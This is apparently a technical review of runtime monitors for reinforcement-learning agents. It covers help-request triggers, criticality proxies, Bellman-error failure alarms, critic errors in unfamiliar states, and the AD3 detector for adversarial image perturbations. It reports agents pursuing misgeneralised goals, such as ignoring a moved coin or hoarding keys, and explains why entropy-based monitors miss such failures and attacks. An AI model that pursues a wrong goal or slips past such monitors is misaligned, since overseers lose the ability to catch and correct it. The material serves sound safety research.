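The researchers also tried an anomaly detector, Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal observations as close as possible to a single point and scores new observations by their distance from it. One version used the raw game images and another used the activations in the weak agent's penultimate layer. The image version barely beat the action-based triggers. The activation version did clearly better, but only about as well as random requests. It requested help throughout the levels, and its requests did not correlate with the appearance of the coin, so it may have done well for the same reason as random requests.

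### Does the agent represent the coin?

To find out how much better the timing of help requests could be, Trinh and colleagues trained two policies directly on the test levels. At each step, these policies chose only whether the weak agent or the expert would act. They are upper bounds, not practical methods, because an operator rarely has access to the new conditions in advance. Both far outperformed every other method and also outperformed the expert playing alone.

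One policy received the raw image and requested help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and 0% when it was absent. The other received only the weak agent's internal features and requested help on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. The second policy tended to request help near ledges, where the expert could decide whether to jump and how far. Many coins in these levels lie on ledges, so help there often leads to the coin even if the policy cannot detect coins.

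Trinh and colleagues infer that the weak agent's features do not represent the coin. If they are right, two images that differ only in the coin can have the same features. The action probabilities depend on the image only through the features the network computes from it, so these two images would also have the same action probabilities, the same entropy and the same score from any detector that uses only those features, and no threshold on the entropy or the score could separate them.

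The help rates are not strong enough evidence for this conclusion. They suggest that the upper-bound policy did not use the coin as a cue to ask for help, but the features could still contain some information about it. Asking at ledges already earned a high reward, so the policy may have had little to gain from learning to use a faint signal. The gap between 6.1% and 13.4% may exist because difficult ledges are more common in scenes without the coin, or because the features do carry some information about the coin and the policy used it to ask less often.

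A more direct test would train a simple classifier to predict from the features whether the coin is in view. Trinh and colleagues report no such test. They also examined only the penultimate layer, and earlier layers might encode information about the coin that is lost in later ones.

In the agents that Langosco and colleagues trained, the critic gave much higher values at the end of a level than elsewhere, based on 950 images from different stages of the levels. A visible coin made no discernible difference. Because the critic shares most of its network with the policy, this supports the idea that the network largely ignores the coin.

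However, the agents missed the coin less often than they would have if they had ignored it, which the researchers estimated by measuring how often an agent would run into an invisible coin by accident. The agents must therefore have reacted to the coin in some way. Maps of the pixels that most affected the critic's output also highlighted the coin occasionally, though the end wall seemed more important. The weak agent in the help experiment was a different trained network, but a network that makes little use of the coin fits the evidence better than one that doesn't represent it at all.

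The difference matters when designing a monitor. If the features encode the coin but the action probabilities barely depend on it, a detector that reads the features could succeed where entropy fails. If the network represents the coin but the policy still strongly favours running right, low entropy correctly reflects a decisive policy with the wrong goal.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when no object is missing. In another game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When they reversed the ratio, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It must have represented both keys and chests to play the game.

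Better features would not be enough either. The raw-image version of Deep SVDD received the coin's pixels as input and still barely beat the action-based triggers. Trinh and colleagues point out that the coin covers few pixels compared with the background, the ground and the monsters. Without information about the task, a detector has no basis for giving those pixels special weight. The upper-bound policy with the raw image learned their importance from rewards on the test levels.

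Different parts of the same agent can reflect different wrong goals. Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. The critic, however, gave its highest values just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to value the wall. A monitor would therefore infer a different goal from the critic's values than from the agent's actions.

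The agents ignored the coin because of the training levels, not because they couldn't learn about it. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents ran past it much less often in testing. This remedy is easy to apply, but engineers have to anticipate which coincidence in the training levels won't hold later. If they can, they can often fix the problem through training, without a monitor.

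### Other games and simulated robot arms

The researchers who ran the help experiment later tested similar methods much more widely. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) defines a task called Learning to Yield and Request Control, or YRC. A novice agent has mastered the training tasks, and an expert is good at the test tasks. A coordination policy decides at every step which of them acts. It can use the observation and the novice's internal computations, but its training cannot involve the expert or the test tasks. *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the same work, calls this unsupervised form YRC-0.

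The first version reports results for 19 environments: 3 grid worlds, 11 video games from the same suite as CoinRun, and 5 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The test tasks have larger grids, harder levels, or objects with unfamiliar shapes and colours. The robot-arm novices learned by imitating 100 demonstrations, while the others learned from reward with PPO.

The benchmark includes CoinRun, but the levels change from easy to hard. It therefore mostly tests whether a monitor can detect when a task has become too difficult for the novice, rather than when the novice is pursuing the wrong goal.

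Danesh and colleagues tested thresholds on five scores from the action distribution: the highest logit, the highest probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, the entropy and the energy score. They compared these with Deep SVDD, random requests and several fixed rules. Each method's overall score combined its results over a range of penalties for expert help, up to a penalty at which leaving everything to the expert would earn about zero reward.

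An operator cannot try out thresholds on the test tasks, so the researchers chose them in a simulation of the test. A deliberately undertrained copy of the novice played the training tasks with the fully trained novice as its expert, and the researchers kept the threshold that worked best. To make the simulation realistic, they had to know roughly how badly the novice does on the test tasks, which an operator may not know. They also left out environments where the simulation differed too much from the test, so the results may make these methods look better than they are.

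No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Random requests, at a rate chosen in the rehearsal, again beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, so their strong performance is not limited to levels with a moved coin.

Action-based thresholds worked well in some environments, however. In DoorKey, a grid world where the novice must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, a threshold on the highest logit matched the upper-bound policies trained on the test tasks. In the game Climber, thresholds on the action distribution were statistically indistinguishable from the upper bound. In LavaGap, where stepping into lava is fatal, the methods closest to the upper bound were a threshold on the gap between the two highest probabilities and a version of Deep SVDD that used the novice's features and action probabilities.

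Danesh and colleagues suggest that the deadly lava cleanly separates confident actions from uncertain ones. This might also explain why the moved coin gave different results. The lava was deadly in training too, so the novice had to learn where it was. The CoinRun agent never lost reward in training by running past a coin, because it never had the chance to run past one.

On the robot-arm tasks, every practical method fell well short of even the weakest upper-bound policy. In the task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, the best thresholds scored 0.73 and the weakest upper-bound policy scored 0.83. On the other four tasks, the upper-bound policies led by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

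The weakest upper-bound policy in the packing task received only the novice's action probabilities, so its performance implies that those probabilities contain more information about when to ask for help than a threshold on a single score captures. But the policy learned to use them by practising with the expert on the test tasks, and an operator facing an unforeseen change cannot train a policy this way.

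When the researchers used their knowledge of the test tasks to choose thresholds, results improved little in most environments, though CoinRun was a notable exception. Replacing the simple rules with learned upper-bound policies improved results substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. So in most environments, the main weakness was the kind of rule rather than the choice of threshold.

The upper-bound policies also did better with the raw observations than with only the novice's features or action probabilities in 15 of the 19 environments. The advantage was smaller in the grid worlds, whose observations are simple and symbolic. This extends a weaker form of the missing-representation argument well beyond CoinRun, namely that training a network only to perform a task often discards information about when it needs help, or leaves it in a form that is hard to extract. It doesn't show that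 the novices lacked a representation of any particular object. The failure of action-based triggers on moved coins also doesn't carry over to every game; DoorKey and Climber are exceptions.

### Caution from uncertainty about reward

An agent can also learn to ask for help without an external rule. In the digit-naming task, Mohammedalamen and colleagues made asking for help an ordinary action with its own reward. When they optimised the agent's policy for one image at a time against the worst case among many reward networks, the agent asked for help on most clothing images.

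This works because the networks predict similar rewards for asking for help and different rewards for the other actions. Asking for help earned 0.25 for every training image, so a network can predict its reward with a constant. Common training methods favour small weights, which leads every network to the same constant, even for a picture of a coat. Their predictions for answering "three" to a coat can differ. If those predictions average 0.4 but the lowest is −0.1, an agent that acts on the average will answer "three", while one that acts on the lowest will ask for help.

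The same agent asked for help on 68% of images of letters. When it didn't, the letter tended to look like a digit, such as "o", "s" or "z". An agent that relies on explicit uncertainty can therefore miss new inputs that closely resemble familiar ones.

How the agents showed caution also depended on whether help was available. In another version of the task, asking for help earned a small reward if a signal in the input showed that help was available. Otherwise, asking brought the same penalty as the worst wrong answer. Mistakes on higher digits were penalised more heavily. When help was available, the cautious agents asked for it on clothing images much more often than the others did. When it wasn't, they never asked and chose lower digits instead.

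In a simple driving task, the agent's caution develops over several steps. A car on a two-lane road earns 1 point for each space it moves forward and loses 2 for each space in the ditch. If it hits an obstacle, it loses points equal to twice its current speed. During training, obstacles appear only in the ditches, but in the new situation they can also appear on the road.

The training data do not show whether an obstacle on the road is harmful. At the top speed of 3, a network that associates the penalty with obstacles predicts 3 − 6 = −3 for a collision on the road, while one that associates it with the ditch predicts 3. If 17 of 20 networks predict 3 and the other three predict −3, the average is 2.1 and driving on at full speed looks attractive. A policy that guards against the worst case, −3, slows down or changes lane. The researchers found that policies that weighted the worst cases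 more heavily drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, while those that followed the average almost always drove at full speed.

An ensemble of reward networks might also help with the moved coin. Some networks might link the reward to the coin and others to the wall, and a cautious agent could respond to this disagreement by collecting the coin on its way or asking for help. But all the networks might link the reward to the wall. Langosco and colleagues found the same misgeneralisation consistently when they repeated training with different random seeds, so separately trained networks can share a shortcut. This evidence is indirect because they trained policies, not reward models. In the driving task, the car had already lost points because of obstacles in the ditch, so learning about obstacles helped the networks predict reward. The coin and the wall were always together in training,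 so learning about the coin separately would not have helped in the same way.

The method of Mohammedalamen and colleagues also required much more than the usual training. They trained 2,000 reward networks, computed a new policy for each new situation, and assumed exact knowledge of how the car moves, so the agent was uncertain only about reward. When they added noise to the rewards and used only 1% of the digit images, preparing for the worst no longer produced caution, because the networks had too few examples to learn that asking for help reliably earns the same reward.

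An agent that doesn't represent its uncertainty can still act cautiously, but whether it does depends on the payoffs. This may be why the agent that Kang and colleagues built abstained on strange images, while the digit-naming agent with a single reward network rarely asked for help. An agent with one estimate per action chooses the safe action only if that action has the highest estimate, and it cannot account for the possibility that its other estimates are wrong.

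## Learned values as warnings of danger

An agent's value estimates can reveal danger that its choice of action doesn't. The delivery robot may turn away from the stairs as decisively as it turns at any junction, but it has a Q-value of −100 only at the stairs. Researchers have used learned values to predict whether a run will end in an accident, to estimate how bad a mistake would be at a given moment, and to detect that an attempt is going worse than expected. All three differ from detecting that a situation is new.

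### Predicting accidents from patterns of Q-values

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) presents a monitor for agents that use Q-values to choose among a fixed set of actions. The monitor first groups states by dividing each Q-value by a chosen bucket width and rounding up. With a width of 5, a state with Q-values (12, 7) becomes (3, 2), because 12/5 is 2.4 and 7/5 is 1.4. A state with Q-values (14, 9.9) also becomes (3, 2), so the monitor treats the two states as the same. A state with (16, 7) becomes (4, 2) and falls into another group.

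The monitor then represents an episode as a list with one entry for each group. An entry is 1 if the agent has visited that group so far and 0 if it hasn't. If there are five groups and the agent has visited the first and the fourth, the list is 1, 0, 0, 1, 0. A random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a different random sample of the data, uses this list to estimate the probability that the episode will end in a safety violation. The estimate doesn't depend on the order in which the agent visited the groups or how many times it visited each one.

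The researchers tested the monitor on three simulated tasks. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and an episode is unsafe if the cart strays too far from the centre. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car rocks back and forth to climb a hill on its right, and an episode is unsafe if the car crosses the left border. In the highway task, the agent drives on a three-lane road and must not hit another vehicle. The researchers trained the forests on 2,200 Cart-Pole episodes (215 unsafe), 2,200 Mountain Car episodes (279 unsafe) and 4,000 highway episodes (222 unsafe). They then ran each monitor on 1,000 new episodes.

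| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average step of the alarm | Average steps left before the violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 (1%) | 41 | 104 |
| Mountain Car | 132 of 132 | 2 (0.2%) | 21 | 74 |
| Highway | 40 of 59 | 46 (4.8%) | 4 | 3 |

The monitor achieved excellent results on Cart-Pole and Mountain Car. On the highway, it missed a third of the collisions, and about half of its alarms were false because collisions were rare. Some warnings came only one step before the crash. Counting how often the car visited each group, rather than just recording whether it did, made predictions more accurate late in the drive but increased false alarms from 46 to 67.

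The monitor raises its alarm early because it uses a cautious estimate of the probability. It averages the trees' estimates and adds 1.96 times their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of trees. If 100 trees average 0.46 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the upper bound is 0.46 + 1.96 × 0.03, or about 0.52, which exceeds the threshold of 0.5. Zolfagharian and colleagues interpret this to mean that the actual probability has a 97.5% chance of being below the bound. But the bound moves towards the average as engineers add trees, even if the forest becomes no more accurate, so it is better understood as a way of lowering the threshold when the trees disagree.

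Zolfagharian and colleagues prefer Q-values to the state because they are more compact and work with any kind of observation. That advantage is hard to see in these tasks. In Mountain Car, the state is two numbers, position and velocity, while the agent has three Q-values. The researchers didn't compare their monitor with one that reads the state, so it may have succeeded partly because these accidents are easy to predict. In their Cart-Pole example, the predicted risk rises as the cart nears the boundary.

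The forest needs labelled examples of unsafe episodes, which is a more serious limit in unfamiliar situations. It learns which patterns of Q-values came before the accidents in its training data, so it can recognise a known danger in a state the agent has never visited if the Q-values look similar. If a new danger produces a different pattern, the forest has no examples to go by.

The grouping could have served as a simple novelty detector, because a state whose Q-values match no known group is direct evidence of something new. Zolfagharian and colleagues considered stopping the agent when it reached such a state, but chose to ignore the unknown groups because there were few of them and the predictions remained accurate. This was reasonable in tests where the agent ran in the environment it had trained in. If a delivery robot entered a new wing and most of its states fell into unknown groups,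 ignoring them would leave the estimated risk almost unchanged.

### Measuring the cost of a mistake

Criticality, the reward an agent would lose by acting at random for n steps, needs no examples of accidents. In the notation of Grushin and colleagues, it is:

c(t, n; π) = E_π[R] − E_π′(t, n)[R]

Here R is the total discounted reward from time step t onwards, and π′(t, n) is the policy that takes n random actions starting at step t and otherwise follows π. Grushin and colleagues call this quantity true criticality, to distinguish it from estimates that take less computation.

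To measure how much reward the agent loses when it is forced to take n random actions, they save the state of a game at step t, let the agent play on, and record its reward. Then they reload the saved state and force the random actions many times, until they are 95% confident that their estimate of the average loss is within 0.2 of the true value. Each replay stops after a fixed number of steps, h. If rewards are spread evenly over time, this leaves out a fraction γ^h of the loss, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, 459 steps reduce that fraction to 1%.

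A real office building can't be reset to an earlier state, and even in a game the replays take too long to run during play. A monitor therefore needs a proxy that it can compute immediately and that tends to rise with true criticality. For agents that learn Q-values, Grushin and colleagues use the highest Q-value minus the lowest. At the stairs, the robot's four actions have Q-values of 8, 6, 6 and −100, so the gap is 108, compared with 2 in the open corridor. For agents that output probabilities, they use the logarithm of the highest probability minus the logarithm of the lowest. This gives 4.57 for probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, and 0.41 for probabilities of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2.

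This proxy and the entropy alarm tested in CoinRun respond to opposite conditions. The first of these two distributions has an entropy of only 0.17 nats, so the alarm would treat the state as familiar, while the proxy would mark it as critical. The second has an entropy of 1.37 nats, which would set off the alarm even though the proxy would indicate that little is at stake.

However, *CARL* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, uses high entropy as the sign of a critical state, and critical states did have clearly higher entropy in its experiments. Whether critical states have high entropy probably depends on which mistakes count. *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2022) defines criticality as the variability of the expected return across the available actions. It also suggests weighting each action by the probability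 that the agent takes it. At the stairs, the unweighted variance of the four values is 2,134. If the robot gives its best action a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, the weighted variance is about 115, and it falls almost to zero if the robot never takes the fatal step.

The plain measure shows how damaging an arbitrary mistake would be, such as one caused by a fault or an unfamiliar observation. For training, the weighted measure is more useful, since it shows how much the outcome depends on choices the agent is undecided about. Entropy can approximate the weighted measure, because an agent that always makes the same choice has no spread of outcomes across its choices.

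### How well the proxies work

Grushin and colleagues compared proxy and true criticality in two Atari games, Pong and the shooting game Beamrider. For each game, they trained one agent with A3C, which outputs action probabilities, and another with APE-X, which learns Q-values. They collected 1,000 pairs of measurements per agent, choosing half of the moments at random and the other half to cover the whole range of proxy values.

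They describe the relationship as weak and noisy. For the A3C agent in Beamrider, a single random action rarely reduced the agent's reward much unless the proxy was above 5. When they forced up to four random actions, many moments had a true criticality of about zero even at the highest proxy values. In Pong, the true criticality didn't rise steadily with the proxy. The Pong agent played almost perfectly, winning by an average of more than 20 points out of a possible 21, yet its network underestimated the importance of moments with proxy values between 4 and 8.

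To get something usable from a noisy proxy, Grushin and colleagues convert it into a safety margin, the number of random actions the agent can take before a stated loss becomes likely. Suppose that, at moments with a proxy value of 3, the loss stays below the following levels 95% of the time:

| Random actions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 |

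An operator who can accept a loss of 0.5 has a safety margin of 4 actions, and one who can accept a loss of 1 has a margin of 8. During play, the monitor only has to compute the proxy and look up the margin.

The noise makes these margins smaller but not necessarily wrong. If some moments with a proxy value of 3 are much more dangerous than the proxy indicates, the 95% levels rise and every moment with that value gets a smaller margin. On 200 held-out measurements per agent, the loss exceeded its 95% level in 0% to 7% of cases, close to the intended 5%. Like conformal calibration, the method works only while new situations resemble those used to build the table.

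The margins also shrank shortly before the agent lost in Beamrider. For a tolerated loss of 1, the A3C agent's margin averaged 9.2 actions over whole episodes and 2.5 on the last step before its ship was destroyed. The APE-X agent's margin fell from 4.7 to 2.0, but four steps before the end it was still 4.5, barely below its average. At the usual speed of an Atari game, a warning after that point would give a human much less than a second to react.

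The most quoted result is that 47% of the A3C agent's losses came right after a step whose proxy value was among the highest 5%. For APE-X, the figure was 22%. An uninformative proxy would give 5%, so both proxies are informative. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising 5% of decisions could prevent almost half of the losses. This assumes that a supervisor can still save the ship one step before its destruction. The percentages are also a poor measure of false alarms. In an episode of 2,000 steps, the highest 5% would be 100 steps, and at most one of them would come right before the loss.

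This success is odd because true criticality can be low, or even negative, at these moments. Suppose the robot has confused two directions and is about to drive down the stairs. Its chosen action is worth −100 and the other three are worth 8, 6 and 6, so a random action is worth −20 on average. The criticality is −100 − (−20) = −80, which is negative because a random action would be better on average. The gap between the robot's highest and lowest Q-values may still be 108, since it has learned that one direction at the stairs is terrible and is wrong only about which one.

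Grushin and colleagues give a similar explanation for Beamrider. The agent learned from many similar moments in which its choice was right and mattered a lot, so the proxy stays high even when the agent makes the wrong choice. This works only if the moment resembles dangerous ones from training, because training would not have created a large gap for a kind of danger the agent has never met.

### Random mistakes and small ones

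Random actions are a convenient model of mistakes, but not always a realistic one. A robot arm, for example, is more likely to miss its target by a few millimetres than to move in a random direction. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (Grushin, Woods and colleagues, 2023) uses random actions rather than the worst possible ones because the policy itself would have to identify the worst ones, and it may be mistaken about them.

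Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, define criticality as the harm done by the worst small error. For each of several robot policies that had learned by imitating demonstrations, they trained an adversary that adds small disturbances to the robot's actions to make it fail, and a critic that estimates the chance of success. If that chance is 0.9 when the robot acts as demonstrated and 0.3 under the worst disturbance the adversary finds, the criticality is roughly 0.6.

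In a simulated task where a robot picks up a hammer and drives in a nail, this measure peaked just before the grasp, while the gripper was lining up with the handle. A small error at this point leads to a bad grip and a dropped hammer. Two measures based on ordinary Q-values, the variance across actions and the gap between the best and the average action, missed this phase. They peaked later, during contact, when large changes in the action affect the Q-values most.

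To check their measure on more than one example, Ciftci and colleagues trained new policies with extra weight on critical moments. The average success rate across four simulated tasks was 61.5%, compared with 48.5% for equal weights, 49.2% for weights based on the variance of Q-values, and 46.0% for weights based on the gap. The new measure didn't help on one of the four tasks, inserting a peg. On a real robot, over 25 runs each, the success rate rose from 56% to 76% for stacking cubes and from 56% to 88% for hanging up a roll of tape.

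These results are indirect evidence about danger, because they measure how useful the scores are for training, not for raising alarms. But they suggest that the easily computed gap between Q-values can miss dangerous moments when the likely mistakes are small. The better measure takes more work because the adversary has to practise making the robot fail, which took 50 real attempts at stacking cubes and 150 at hanging up the tape.

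### When the critic's estimates break their own forecast

A robot can fail at a moment that was never critical, and it can keep failing for a long time without doing anything dramatic. A monitor can detect such failures by comparing a critic's current value estimate with one from slightly earlier.

Du, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *To Err is Robotic*, trained a critic to estimate how many steps a robot needs to finish its task. Each unfinished step has a reward of −1, so a state 60 steps from success has a value of −60. If all goes well, the value 20 steps later should be −40. Suppose the robot drops the object in the meantime and the value is −58. The robot has used 20 steps and needs another 58, which makes 78 instead of the 60 in the earlier estimate. The difference of 18 is the Bellman error:

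Bellman error = V(earlier state) − (rewards since then + V(current state)) = −60 − (−20 − 58) = 18

The Bellman error is named after the Bellman equation, which relates present and future values and also governs the Q-values in the delivery example. A positive error means that the earlier estimate was too optimistic, so the current strategy is going worse than the critic predicted. An error of zero means that the robot is doing as well as predicted.

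Estimates fluctuate, so small positive errors are common even when nothing is wrong. Du and colleagues therefore had the critic output a probability for each of 50 levels of progress. The monitor uses these probabilities to compute a mean and standard deviation for the progress made over the last 20 steps, or one second. It raises an alarm only if the mean plus two standard deviations is below 20. If the mean is 8 steps and the standard deviation is 5, the sum is 18 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the standard deviation is 8, the sum is 24 and the robot continues.

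After an alarm, the robot withdraws its arm and tries again. It samples several action chunks from its policy and executes the one that stays furthest from the places where earlier attempts failed. Both the policy and the critic learned from expert demonstrations, without reinforcement learning. The demonstrations included very few recoveries from mistakes, so the policy alone had little chance to learn to start over.

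In simulation, the researchers had a robot arm lift various objects and a shower caddy with some of its handles blocked by an invisible obstacle. On a real arm, they used toy kitchen objects, some covered in slippery film. Without the monitor, the simulated robot often hovered with its gripper closed over an object it had dropped. The full method raised average success by more than 20 percentage points in simulation and more than 50 on the real robot, where each result comes from 20 trials. It also more than doubled success at opening a cabinet door, but the researchers lost access to the cabinet before running all the comparisons.

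Du and colleagues found that the timing of their monitor's alarms mattered. To test whether the robot would benefit from simply starting over now and then, as the weak CoinRun agent benefited from random help, they made it withdraw at fixed intervals based on how long an expert needs. The monitor did better than this in all but one test condition, even without steering the robot away from earlier failures. In the simulated lifting task, the robot needed 205 steps on average without retries, 206 with retries at fixed intervals and 174 with retries triggered by the monitor. Steering away from earlier failures reduced this to 162.

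The method also helped with objects from the training set, so an alarm indicates that an attempt is failing, not that the object is unfamiliar. The alarm also comes only after something has gone wrong, often within a second of the object slipping. That is soon enough if the robot has dropped a toy, but too late if it has driven off the top step of a staircase.

### Critics in states they have never seen

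All of these signals depend on learned estimates, which are unreliable in states the agent has never visited. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why errors in learned values tend to be overestimates when an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience. The update for a Q-value uses the highest Q-value in the next state. If one of the next actions never occurs in the data, its estimate may be far too high, and the update will then use that estimate because it is the highest.

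Suppose every action at a junction is really worth 5 points, but the recordings contain no left turns, and the robot estimates 9 for turning left and 4.8, 5 and 5.1 for the other actions. A move towards the junction should be worth −1 + 0.9 × 5 = 3.5. The update uses the highest estimate, which gives −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1, and the error spreads to earlier states. A robot still learning by trial and error would eventually turn left and correct the mistake. After training ends, nothing corrects the estimates in a new wing.

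In *Shape Your Body*, Bohlinger and Peters (2026) trained a critic on simulated walking robots with many different body designs, then used it without further training to search for better designs. When the search maximised the predicted value without constraint, it often found designs that had high predicted values but performed terribly. For a four-legged robot, the unconstrained search lowered the real return by 19 points on average. With a penalty for moving far from a sensible reference design, the search raised the return by 21 points.

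The researchers then exaggerated the designs that the restricted search had found, moving them further from the starting point. The predicted and real returns agreed up to two to five times the original distance, depending on the robot. Beyond that, the real return began to collapse while the predictions stayed high. For one humanoid, this gap was already visible at five times the distance.

The free search is a harsh test because it looks for designs whose value the critic overestimates, and an unfamiliar corridor isn't selected that way. But an agent that always takes the action with the highest Q-value carries out a small search of the same kind. Exaggerating the designs also produced the same failure without any further search.

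Such errors affect the three kinds of warning differently. A forest trained on patterns of Q-values receives patterns it has never seen. The gap between the best and worst action may be small because the agent never learned that one of them is fatal. The Bellman error is somewhat less affected because it depends on how estimates change. Du and colleagues argue that even if the current state is unfamiliar, the state one second earlier was probably familiar, so at least the forecast made from that earlier state is reliable. They observed that unfamiliar mistakes caused drastic inconsistencies in the estimates.

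That argument covers only one of the two estimates. If the critic gives the unfamiliar state too high a value, the robot appears to be on schedule and no alarm goes off. Some errors may also depend on how far the robot is from its goal. Kang and colleagues found that the outputs of many networks drift towards a constant as inputs become stranger. If a critic's estimate drifted to −50, a robot 10 steps from its goal would seem to have lost 40 steps, which would set off the alarm, but a robot 90 steps away would seem to have gained 40, which would not. If the whole task is unfamiliar from the start, the earlier estimate is no more reliable than the current one.

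A change in dynamics doesn't always change the correct Q-values. If the office waxes the floor of a storeroom that is on none of the robot's routes, the correct values of its deliveries stay the same. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) presents a proof that any change in the dynamics changes the correct Q-values, and concludes that the variance of the critic's estimates is guaranteed to reveal the change. The proof mistakenly treats an upper limit on the effect of a change as a lower limit.

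If a robot can't see a change, such as fresh wax on a floor, its critic's estimates stay the same even when the correct values change. Comparing several critics doesn't help. A Bellman error can reveal such a change, because the robot slips and makes less progress than the critic predicted.

Critics trained specifically to estimate safety have similar problems. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) tested a critic that predicts the next state with a model of the normal dynamics and then estimates how safe that state is. When conditions changed, its estimates deviated significantly from the true safety values. A version that took the action as a direct input instead of relying on the model was less affected.

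The critic's design also matters for language models. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) compared a standard critic, which outputs a number directly, with a generative critic, which produces its assessment by generating text. On familiar data, the generative critic's squared error was only modestly lower. Its advantage grew as the test data moved further from the training data, and on a set of competition mathematics problems its error was less than half that of the standard critic. A better critic can therefore remain useful further from its training data, but its estimate alone still doesn't show when the data is too unfamiliar for the estimate to be reliable.

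Disagreement between value estimates may warn of danger. The critic that Bohlinger and Peters used had three output branches, whose estimates began to disagree clearly before the real return collapsed. *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) replaced recorded actions step by step with random ones and compared two critics' predictions with the returns that followed. Across six levels of replacement, the disagreement between the critics had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the size of their error.

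The second result is weaker than it sounds. With only six levels, a rank correlation of 0.94 means the two rankings were identical except for one swapped pair of neighbours. It shows that disagreement and error grow together on average, but not that disagreement identifies which individual estimates are wrong. The states were also of a familiar kind, since only the actions changed.

Comparing critics uses them as a small ensemble, so it measures uncertainty explicitly and goes beyond reading a single agent's values. It can be done without extra training, because some common methods already train two critics to guard against overestimation, and a monitor could compare those. Soft actor-critic, which Ciftci and colleagues used for their adversary, is one such method. Comparison won't reveal errors that the critics have in common, and these are more likely if the critics share their early layers,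 as the three branches in *Shape Your Body* do.

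## Unusual action sequences as a sign of attack

An agent can also behave badly because someone is deliberately altering what it observes. An attacker who knows the policy's network can calculate tiny changes to an image that push the agent towards a bad action. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Tekgul, Marchal and colleagues, 2021) tested such attacks on agents playing the Atari games Pong, Freeway and Breakout. The attacks changed the brightness of each pixel by at most 1% of the range from black to white. A deep Q-network that normally won Pong by 21 points lost by about 20 or 21 points under each of five attacks. Random noise of similar strength made little difference.

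Such small changes matter because there are so many pixels. The agent's input is four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. Suppose that changing any one of them by 0.01 shifts the gap between two actions' logits by only 0.0001. If every number changes by 0.01 in a random direction, the effects mostly cancel out and the gap typically shifts by about 0.02. If an attacker chooses the directions so that all the effects add up, the gap shifts by 2.8, which multiplies the odds between the two actions by about 17.

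Altered images are hard for a monitor to catch because they look normal to a person and the policy may be confident in the wrong action. If an attack swaps the delivery robot's probabilities for "forward" (0.97) and "left" (0.01), the entropy is still 0.17 nats, so an entropy alarm doesn't go off. Kang and colleagues' explanation for why strange inputs make networks less decisive doesn't help here, since images altered to fool their classifier had the opposite effect.

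### Comparing action patterns with KL divergence

A single wrong action may look ordinary, but a lasting attack can change how actions follow one another. Tekgul and colleagues used this idea to build the Action Distribution Divergence Detector (AD3). It records only which actions the agent takes and ignores the images and action probabilities.

AD3 first counts how often each action follows any given action in 12 normal episodes. These conditional frequencies contain more information than the total for each action. Suppose one Pong paddle repeatedly moves up for ten steps and then down for ten, while another switches direction at every step. Both move up half the time, but after moving up, the first paddle moves up again nine times in ten and the second never does.

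During play, AD3 compares the current episode's frequencies with the learned ones by their Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) · log(P(a) / Q(a))

Here P might be the current distribution and Q the learned one. The divergence is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose that, after moving forward, the delivery robot normally moves forward again 90% of the time and turns 10% of the time, but today the figures are 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.1) = −0.24 + 0.55 = 0.31. Swapping P and Q gives 0.23, so a threshold set for one order is not valid for the other.

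AD3 sets its threshold at a high percentile of the divergences in another 24 normal episodes, between the 90th and the 100th depending on the game and agent. It raises an alarm only if the divergence is above the threshold for most of a window (in Pong, 90% of 200 steps).

AD3 also needs a warm-up period, because frequencies from a few actions are unreliable. On a normal day, the robot has an 8% chance of turning after at least two of its first five forward moves, which gives a divergence of 0.31 or more. Over 100 forward moves, a 40% share of turns would be practically impossible by chance. In Pong, AD3 ignores the first 400 steps, so with the 200-step window it needs roughly 600 steps to raise an alarm, or about 40 seconds at 15 decisions per second.

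### How well AD3 worked

Tekgul and colleagues tested AD3 in each game against five attacks on three types of agent (DQN, A2C and PPO), over ten episodes. AD3 raised no false alarms in Pong or Freeway. It detected every attacked episode in Pong, but in Freeway it missed some in 3 of the 15 combinations of agent and attack, and detected only half in the worst of these.

Attacks were harder to detect in Breakout. With the DQN agent, AD3 caught every attacked episode for four attacks, but only 70% of its alarms were correct. For the fifth, it caught 20% of the attacked episodes, and only 20% of its alarms were correct. An attacked agent can lose at Breakout in as few as 112 steps, so the researchers had to shorten the warm-up to 60 steps and the window to 40. AD3 therefore had to classify episodes before the agent's action frequencies had settled.

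The reported figure is the share of alarms that were correct, which can differ a lot from the false-alarm rate. If a test contains ten attacked and ten normal episodes, and the detector catches all ten attacks with 70% of its alarms correct, it has also raised about four false alarms, a false-alarm rate of around 40%. In real use, where attacks are rare, nearly all its alarms would be false.

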